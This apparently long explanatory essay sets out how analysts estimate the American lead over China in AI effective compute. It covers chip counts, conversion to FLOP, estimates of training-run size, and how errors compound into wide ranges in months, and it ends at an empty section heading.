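# Why estimates of an AI lead in effective compute carry wide error bars

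## What a lead in effective compute means and how it becomes a number of months

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, multiplied by how efficiently the training algorithms used it. Analysts compare companies or whole countries on this measure and usually report the gap as time, such as the number of months by which the United States leads China. People cited these figures in 2025 and 2026 when arguing about chip exports to China and whether American companies had a large enough lead to slow down. An estimate such as "six months ahead" comes from multiplying many factors together, and outsiders have to guess several of them.

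### Training, and what it costs in computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total, like the kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill, rather than a speed. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* uses the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP. A machine of that speed would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers run many chips at once. Using them continuously to produce one model is called a training run.

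In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of data, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as equivalent to training a compressor. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation for the training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Researchers evaluate the trained model by its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text held back from training.

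Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants at this stage. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

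### Adjusting computation for better algorithms

Developers can get better AI performance from a FLOP in 2026 than they could in 2020. OpenAI suggested in 2020 that people adjust compute from different years much as they adjust dollars for inflation. The adjustment is for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance, relative to some reference date or rival. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes much of the measured gain to better training data.

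Effective compute is then

E = C × A

where C is physical training compute in FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency, with A = 1 for the reference.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It checks the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, the graph of performance against training compute, and finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. So A is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Effective compute, in 2025 terms, rose tenfold from 10^25 to 10^26, with a factor of 3 coming from more computation and about 3.3 from better use of it.

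Some innovations help more in larger runs, but E = C × A treats A as one number for runs of every size. Suppose the company in the same example trains the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP and finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model. The efficiency gain is now 2.5 instead of 3.3, though the algorithms haven't changed. This matters when comparing two rivals of unequal size, because the one with smaller runs may get less out of the same method.

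### From a ratio to months

The lead ratio is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's:

R = E(leader) / E(follower) = [C(leader) / C(follower)] × [A(leader) / A(follower)]

A leader with four times the physical compute and 2.5 times the efficiency has R = 10. If both sides adopt the same efficiency improvement, R doesn't change, because the improvement multiplies A by the same factor in the numerator and denominator. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it, a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap.

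Turning R into time requires one more quantity, the growth factor g, which is the number by which effective compute at the frontier (among the leading developers) is multiplied in a year. After t years the frontier has grown by g^t. The lead in time is the t at which that growth equals the ratio:

g^t = R, so t = ln(R) / ln(g), and the lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

This calculation divides distance by speed, with both on a logarithmic scale. Tom Davidson used the same division in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The distance was four orders of magnitude of effective compute (a factor of 10,000). In the simplest version, the speed was half an order of magnitude a year, which gave an estimate of eight years.

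Applied to a lead, the formula gives these values in months:

| Lead ratio R | g = 10 | g = 30 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 100 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

The same tenfold lead equals a year in the first column and half a year in the last, because the frontier covers a factor of ten sooner when it moves faster. Anyone who quotes a lead in months has assumed a value of g, even if they don't state it.

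The growth factor g is poorly known. It is the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. For physical compute, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives an older figure of 4 to 5 times a year for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a trend data page updated in November 2026, says the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is a different quantity, but it hardly suggests a speed-up. For efficiency, the best guess in Epoch AI's February essay was 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50. If physical compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency grows 2 to 50 times, g lies between 8 and 200. Even if the ratio were known to be exactly 10, the lead could then be anywhere from 5 to 13 months.

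Efficiency gains common to both sides cancel out of R but still count toward g. A year of fast shared progress therefore shortens the lead in months, even though the follower's effective compute hasn't grown relative to the leader's.

The formula also assumes a steady g, and in 2026 that looked doubtful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, which is another way of stating pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Loss on one company's test data is not effective compute, so the sevenfold change does not carry over directly to g, but it is a reason not to estimate g from an old trend line. If g was 10 until six months ago and has been 100 since,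 and the follower trails by a factor of 100, the formula gives a lead of 12 months at the current rate. The actual lead is 18 months, because the leader took six months to gain the latest factor of ten and a full year to gain the one before.

The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's own growth rate, so the lead in months also doesn't forecast when that will happen. If R = 10 and the frontier grows tenfold a year, the lead is 12 months. But a follower growing fivefold a year needs about 17 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader keeps growing during that time.

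### Two routes to an estimate

An input-based estimate uses chips, training runs and efficiency to calculate R, then converts R to months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used this method to defend its forecast that China would trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15%. If each country were a single developer with equal algorithms, that fivefold ratio would equal a lead of 8.4 months at g = 10. But chips spread across many companies can't all be used for one training run. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of world compute into a national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. The ratio drops to between 1.5 and 2, which gives a lead of two to four months at g = 10. If g is about 4, the formula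 gives roughly the forecast three to six months. Comparing the largest projects instead of whole countries changed the estimate more than most disputes over the number of smuggled chips could.

An output-based estimate uses test scores. The analyst finds when the leader and the follower each first reached a given score, and the time between those dates is the benchmark lag. Single tests soon become too easy, so analysts often prefer a capability index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This method gives the lead in months directly, and the analyst needs g only to convert the lag back into a ratio. A six-month lag implies an R of about 3 if g is 10, and 10 if g is 100.

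The two routes go wrong in different places. Test scores cover only the models and abilities that developers have put on show, and a follower can raise its scores by training on the leader's outputs. Chip counts are blind to unpublished algorithms. That makes each a useful check on the other, and a careful estimate uses both, in roughly this order:

1. Count each side's chips and convert them into usable computation.
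2. Estimate how much of that computation went into the rival's training runs.
3. Choose a yearly rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency.
4. Infer the efficiency gains that developers keep secret.
5. Allow for latent ability, meaning what an existing model could do after cheap further post-training.
6. Separate the follower's own progress from what it takes from the leader.
7. Check the result against benchmark lags.
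8. Combine the uncertainties into one range.

Even a good range for the lead doesn't settle how effective compute turns into capability, or when a lead in capability would be decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals who resist. It also doesn't settle how to act on a figure that may change with next month's evidence.

### Who uses the number

The most familiar use of these estimates is in judging export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls on AI chips, despite failures in implementation, imposed costs that substantially slowed China and so maintained the American lead. The AI Futures Project also estimated the policy's effect over time. It expected a strong lead lasting to 2035 and beyond if the controls were strictly enforced, and otherwise a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030.

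The size of the lead in months also matters for decisions about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, and that developers could gain this time through coordination without giving up the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Whether the lead is 5 months or 13 makes little difference to Lifland's argument, because both fall far short of many years, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether its companies could pause for nine months on their own.

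Estimates of the lead also matter to military planners. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage soon may consider sabotage or attack while it still has the means, and it would use its estimate of the lead to judge how long it has left to act. An overestimate could be enough to cause such a decision.

### What an error bar on a lead means

An error bar is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, which leaves a one in five chance that the true value is outside that range. The best guess is in the middle of the range in ratios, since 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10. It is therefore well below the plain average of the two ends, which is 26.

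Errors in this field tend to be multiplicative because the quantities themselves are multiplied together. An analyst who misjudges a rival's chip stock or efficiency by some factor misjudges R by the same factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so factors of error become margins that an analyst can add and compare. Suppose the compute ratio could be off by a factor of 2 and the efficiency ratio by a factor of 3. If both err in the same direction, R is off by a factor of 6. If the two errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and the usual rule, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared logarithmic errors, gives a factor of about 3.7.

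Because the months formula uses the logarithm of R, an error of a given factor in R shifts the estimate by the same number of months whatever the size of the lead. At g = 10, a factor of 2 is 3.6 months, so a tenfold lead known to within a factor of 2 is 12 months, give or take 3.6. An error in g instead stretches or shrinks the whole figure in proportion.

The same error factor is larger relative to the lead when the lead is small. For example, the top of the range in the AI Futures Project's scenario is a ratio of 2. If that ratio could be off by a factor of 3.7 either way, then at g = 10 the central estimate is a lead of 3.6 months, and the range runs from about 10 months ahead to 3 months behind.

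## Counting chips and converting them into usable computation

Physical compute, the C in the lead ratio, is the part of the estimate that outsiders come closest to observing. Analysts can use chip makers' reported revenue, factory output, customs records, or data centres' power draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, used sales to estimate the world's stock of AI chips, drawing on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Each method gives a number of chips, dollars or megawatts, which analysts must then convert into computation.

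### A common unit

A raw chip count is misleading because chips differ so much in speed. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing Epoch AI's customs data, reported that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

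The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a better unit for training than for running finished models. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, counts as 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to add up every source of Chinese chips, converts about 1.5 million H20s into 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and according to ChinaTalk it arguably beats the H100 at running finished models. Growth rates also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

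### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest case, because it has disclosed its power capacity, which was about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI had to allow for several errors in turning that into chips:

- OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so the figure could be off by 50 megawatts either way.
- It probably refers to computing equipment alone. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the true figure is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
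- Newer chips do more work per watt, so the answer depends on how long chips took to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI assumes between half a quarter and two quarters.
- Each server needs some additional equipment, which raises the power per chip by anything from nothing to 35%.

The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI got a similar figure, 1.64 million, when it started from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. For the end of 2024, however, the same two methods disagreed by about a third. So an analyst who has the company's own disclosure can still be wrong by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, which is equivalent to about a month and a half of lead at g = 10.

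Chinese data centres are harder to assess because the analyst may have to infer both the power and the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100e, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's model of American developers provide about 945 H100e per megawatt. Applying that figure to Horinger would roughly double the estimate of its computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because they leave out data centres that researchers haven't found.

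### How much each side has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips that five American developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented them. Here they are beside ChinaTalk's total for the whole of China, which also includes rented chips:

| User | Median (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
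| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| All of China | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

OpenAI had about 60% as much computing power as all Chinese users together. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers.

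Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs data to attribute 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. 何 reported that the gap was still widening in the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute was 78%.

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's share is higher, at about 14% of a world total of 20 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from roughly a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, largely in Southeast Asia. Without those, the share falls to 9%, so the two methods give nearly the same figure for compute inside China. Counting the rented chips as China's lowers the national ratio from about 7 to about 5.

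The rented chips are also the most uncertain part of the total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays. This reason seems weak, because chips mostly exchange data with each other during training, and the distance to Beijing doesn't slow that exchange when the chips share a building in Malaysia. Limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad may matter more.

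ChinaTalk's other categories are chips made in China (904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million), chips bought legally from abroad (about 460,000), and smuggled chips (about 452,000). Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The count may therefore be too low because of smuggling as well as undisclosed stockpiles.

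A second ChinaTalk estimate, which started from the computation that Chinese models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million. The two writers worked separately, so the agreement is some evidence for the figure. But ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within an order of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with a published 90% range that extends less than a factor of two in either direction. At g = 10, an error at the edge of that range would change the estimated lead by about two and a half months, while an error of an order of magnitude would change it by a year.

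### How much China makes

Forecasts of Chinese production differ by more than the totals do. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026. About 1.07 million of them would be the new Ascend 950, which counts as half an H100. The others would mostly be the older 910C, which counts as about 0.77 of an H100. Together they would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

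*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in Gulf News, described a plan to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 910Cs, or about 610,000 H100e. Mistaking dies for chips would double the estimate of Huawei's output.

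The lowest forecast comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to the Hudson Institute, it estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, an Nvidia chip much newer than the H100. If a B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's forecast is between two and six times as high. Some of the disagreement may come from the conversion, which depends on whether the forecaster compared the chips on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A B300 is roughly five times as fast as an Ascend 950 on 8-bit numbers but almost seven times as fast on 4-bit ones.

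Forecasters also have to identify the right bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would soon have more than enough capacity. Epoch AI thinks the limit is now high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. If so, an estimate based only on SMIC's capacity would be far too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory to use.

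None of this changes the current national ratio much. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's share is under 4% even on the high forecast. It matters more for China's own total, because the gap between the high and low forecasts is as much as a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of that total.

### From chips to FLOP

To turn chips into training compute, an analyst multiplies four quantities:

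C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of training

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Developers can train with 16-bit numbers, usually in the BF16 format, or with less precise 8-bit numbers, called FP8. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. A total in H100e is based on 8-bit speeds, so a developer that trains in BF16 gets about half the FLOP that the total implies. The 8-bit ratings of some older chips are for integer arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models.

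Even official figures can be ambiguous when they don't state the number format. One reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100e if the operations are 8-bit, or 1.6 million if they are 16-bit. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside the country.

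Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run reaches. It is always well below 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips, and this idle time grows as developers connect more chips. Epoch AI judges that Nvidia's mature software gives higher utilisation than Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Its rated speed is 77% of the H100's, so the rating overstates its relative performance by more than a quarter. This gap matters more now, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

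Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s running in FP8 at 40% utilisation, an invented but plausible figure, perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. In BF16 at 20% utilisation, they perform about 1.5 × 10^26, a quarter as much. These factors cancel out of the lead ratio if the two rivals use the same format and reach the same utilisation. An analyst who doesn't know whether they do should include the possible difference in the error bars.

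### Who gets the chips, and for what

No country trains a model on all its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half.

Each developer then divides its share among different uses. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving customers and doing research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and the rest went to the final training runs that produced released models. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

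In the table below, the American developer has OpenAI's chips and OpenAI's equal split. All the other numbers are invented.

| Developer | Chips (H100e) | Share for R&D | Share of R&D in one run | Chips in the run | American lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1,740,000 | 50% | 25% | 217,500 | |
| Chinese, concentrated | 300,000 | 70% | 40% | 84,000 | 2.6 |
| Chinese, ordinary | 100,000 | 50% | 25% | 12,500 | 17 |

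Both Chinese developers could exist in a country with a seventh of the American total. At g = 10, the national ratio of 7 would imply a lead of 10 months. The ratios between individual runs give a lead of 5 months over the first Chinese developer and 15 months over the second, before accounting for any difference in algorithms.

Comparisons of company spending avoid some of this because they start from developers instead of countries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, so the two Chinese companies together spent less than $680 million.

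Spending is only a rough guide to how many chips a company has. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, had about three quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Chinese companies may also get less computation per dollar. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them, which could turn a tenfold gap in spending into a sixteenfold gap in computation. But some Chinese companies have more chips than MiniMax and Zhipu AI. ByteDance, which has access to a very large cluster in Malaysia, is probably much closer to the American developers.

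### Why a fivefold advantage might be worth only a few months

The AI Futures Project forecast an American lead of only three to six months, despite a fivefold American advantage in chips, because it assumed that China would pool two thirds of its chips in a single project, starting in 2026. It considered this assumption generous to China and expected a wider lead if China pooled its chips late or the United States enforced its chip controls better.

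Newer counts lead to the same answer if China pools its compute. Two thirds of China's 10% share of world compute is about 7%, and OpenAI has 10 to 15%, so the ratio is 1.5 to 2.2. The argument fails without pooling. The AI Futures Project itself put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's compute, and against a rival of that size OpenAI's ratio would be 10 to 15, a lead of at least a year at g = 10. ChinaTalk's count includes separate overseas projects for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which doesn't look much like a single national effort.

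RAND has argued that export controls affect China's whole industry more than individual training runs, and the numbers above fit that view. The concentrated Chinese developer's run would occupy 84,000 H100e, or 3% of ChinaTalk's total. A determined company or government could obtain that many, but would have more trouble obtaining enough for several competitors to experiment, attempt such runs and then serve customers. A small gap between the largest runs is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

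### What developers could disclose

Developers know how they allocate their own compute, and some have begun to publish the figures, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Outsiders can't easily check them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of accounts that would let them do so. The accounts are meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from research to serving customers, but they would also help anyone estimating a lead.

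Under the proposal, a company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and who started it. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. Then it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% goes to serving customers in conversations that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen count this 2% separately because otherwise a company could pass off producing training data as serving customers.

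Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat. At g = 10, that corresponds to about a third of a month of lead, compared with about a month and a half for the error in OpenAI's chip count. But they claim this accuracy only for a version of their scheme with additional auditing measures, and they say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. The scheme also requires the company's cooperation, so an American analyst could not use it on a Chinese developer that hadn't agreed to take part. Its category for capabilities research combines experiments with final training runs, so even with a perfectly audited disclosure, an analyst would still have to estimate the size of the final run.

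## Estimating the size of a rival's training runs

A rival's chip count doesn't show how many FLOP the rival used to train its best model. An analyst can get that figure from the developer, calculate it from the chips used and the length of the run, calculate it from the size of the model and its training data, or guess it from the finished model's price, speed or test scores. For a secretive rival, these methods are listed roughly from most to least reliable. Leading developers rarely publish the figure, so most estimates depend on the last three.

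### From chips and time

The hardware method applies the formula for training compute to a single run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in BF16, so 100,000 of them running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) give:

C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. That range puts the compute estimate between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, a small error for this field. Larger errors come from not knowing how many chips the rival used, or for how long. If an analyst knows only that training took between 45 and 180 days, the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

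Even a developer that describes its hardware may leave out details needed to estimate training compute. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one day of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI had to assume the number format and 30% utilisation to reach an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, used one V100 for a week but didn't state the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

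### From parameters and data

The rule C ≈ 6ND needs no information about chips. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Running the model takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N includes only those active parameters.

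The rule gives about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP for the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. The rule overestimates mainly because it includes parameters that store the vocabulary, which the model looks up without multiplying by them. For today's much larger models, uncertainty about N and D matters far more than this error.

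When a developer has published N and D, Epoch AI prefers this method to the hardware one because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. For a rival that publishes neither, the hardware method is usually better, because satellite images and customs records can reveal something about a cluster but not how many tokens a company trained a model on.

### From the finished model

Without N and D, analysts start from the product's price and speed. A model with more active parameters costs more to run and usually produces text more slowly on the same chips, so price and speed give a rough idea of N. Analysts then have to assume how much data the developer would have used for a model of that size.

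A model's test scores also give clues to its training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so.

This last method is risky for estimating a lead because it assumes that the rival's algorithms are about as efficient as those of the reference models, which is one of the things the analyst is trying to find out. An analyst who estimates C this way and then uses the same test scores to estimate A is reasoning in a circle. Epoch AI recommends excluding compute estimates made this way from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

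### How wrong the estimates could be

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval. The last column converts the interval to months of lead.

| Label | Error either way | Typical basis | Months at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation is missing | 5.7 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | Other details, such as the number format, are also unclear | 12 |
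| Speculative | factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time, as with GPT-4 | 18 |

The label applies to whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label. But a lead ratio depends on a compute figure for each side. If each figure has an independent error of a factor of 10, the ratio could be off by a factor of about 26, which equals 17 months of lead at g = 10.

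Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. Both are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders know that R1 has 37 billion active parameters because DeepSeek released it for anyone to download. But the o1 figure, which Epoch AI called speculative, assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

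A tenfold difference in compute would be a year's lead at g = 10 if the two companies' algorithms were equally good. But if "speculative" means the same here as in Epoch AI's database, o1's compute could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27. That range includes the estimate for R1, so we can't tell from these figures whether o1 took more compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

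Outsiders can rarely check their estimates, but on 4 December 2026 Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. Many used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

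backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relayed McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main compute figure. If other outside estimates also leave out post-training, they were even further off than a direct comparison suggests.

The word "most" allows exceptions, which may be the models that are most important to an estimate of the lead. Vladimir Nesov, an analyst who posts on the forum, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. The statement also left out unreleased models, and 机器之心 reported that Anthropic had at least three of these by November.

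It can also be unclear which computation belongs to which model. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, anyone estimating Opus's training computation would have to decide how much of Mythos's to include.

Anthropic could benefit from low figures because they make the company look efficient and support its argument that regulators shouldn't rely on compute alone. But McCandlish conceded that publishing them had a competitive downside, as *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reported. McCandlish also used them to argue for a lower legal threshold, which might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Outsiders can't yet check the claim, but that might change under a plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give independent evaluators about the same access to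 internal data as the company's own risk assessors have.

If public estimates are typically too high, averaging over many models won't remove the error. It would cancel out of the lead ratio only if analysts overestimated both sides equally. That seems unlikely because Chinese developers release more of their best models openly, which probably makes outside estimates of their runs more accurate. Public estimates therefore probably overstate the American advantage in physical training compute. If so, American algorithms must be more efficient than those estimates imply.

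### A worked revision

In response to the disclosure, Nesov, a forum analyst, revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Anthropic has not confirmed either version. The token and FLOP totals are calculated from the other figures.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
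| Training compute (6ND) | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Size of the cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, which is about seven months of lead at g = 10, although the models hadn't changed. Neither change to the inputs looks large. But if a developer uses k tokens for each parameter, then D = kN and the rule becomes C ≈ 6kN², so any error in the number of parameters is squared. Going from 650 to 450 billion parameters cuts the compute by a factor of 2.1, and halving k cuts it by another factor of two.

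Nesov's method also shows why prices are weak evidence. The earlier guess was based on Anthropic's chips reaching 60 to 70% utilisation when serving customers. A model half the size would cost much less to serve at that utilisation, so Anthropic's profit margin would come out too high. Nesov made the numbers fit again by lowering the assumed utilisation to about 40%. A large model on well-used chips can cost the same to run as a smaller one on poorly used chips, so an analyst can't tell from the price which one the company has.

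The hardware estimate fell only by half, because the revised guess also assumes that Anthropic trained in BF16, which is half as fast as 8-bit training. Epoch AI's database counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Two rivals that run equal clusters for the same length of time can therefore appear to differ by a factor of two in training compute if they use different number formats.

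Nesov also lowered the expected size of the first run for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. Epoch AI had apparently not revised its estimates by the day after the disclosure.

### What the final run leaves out

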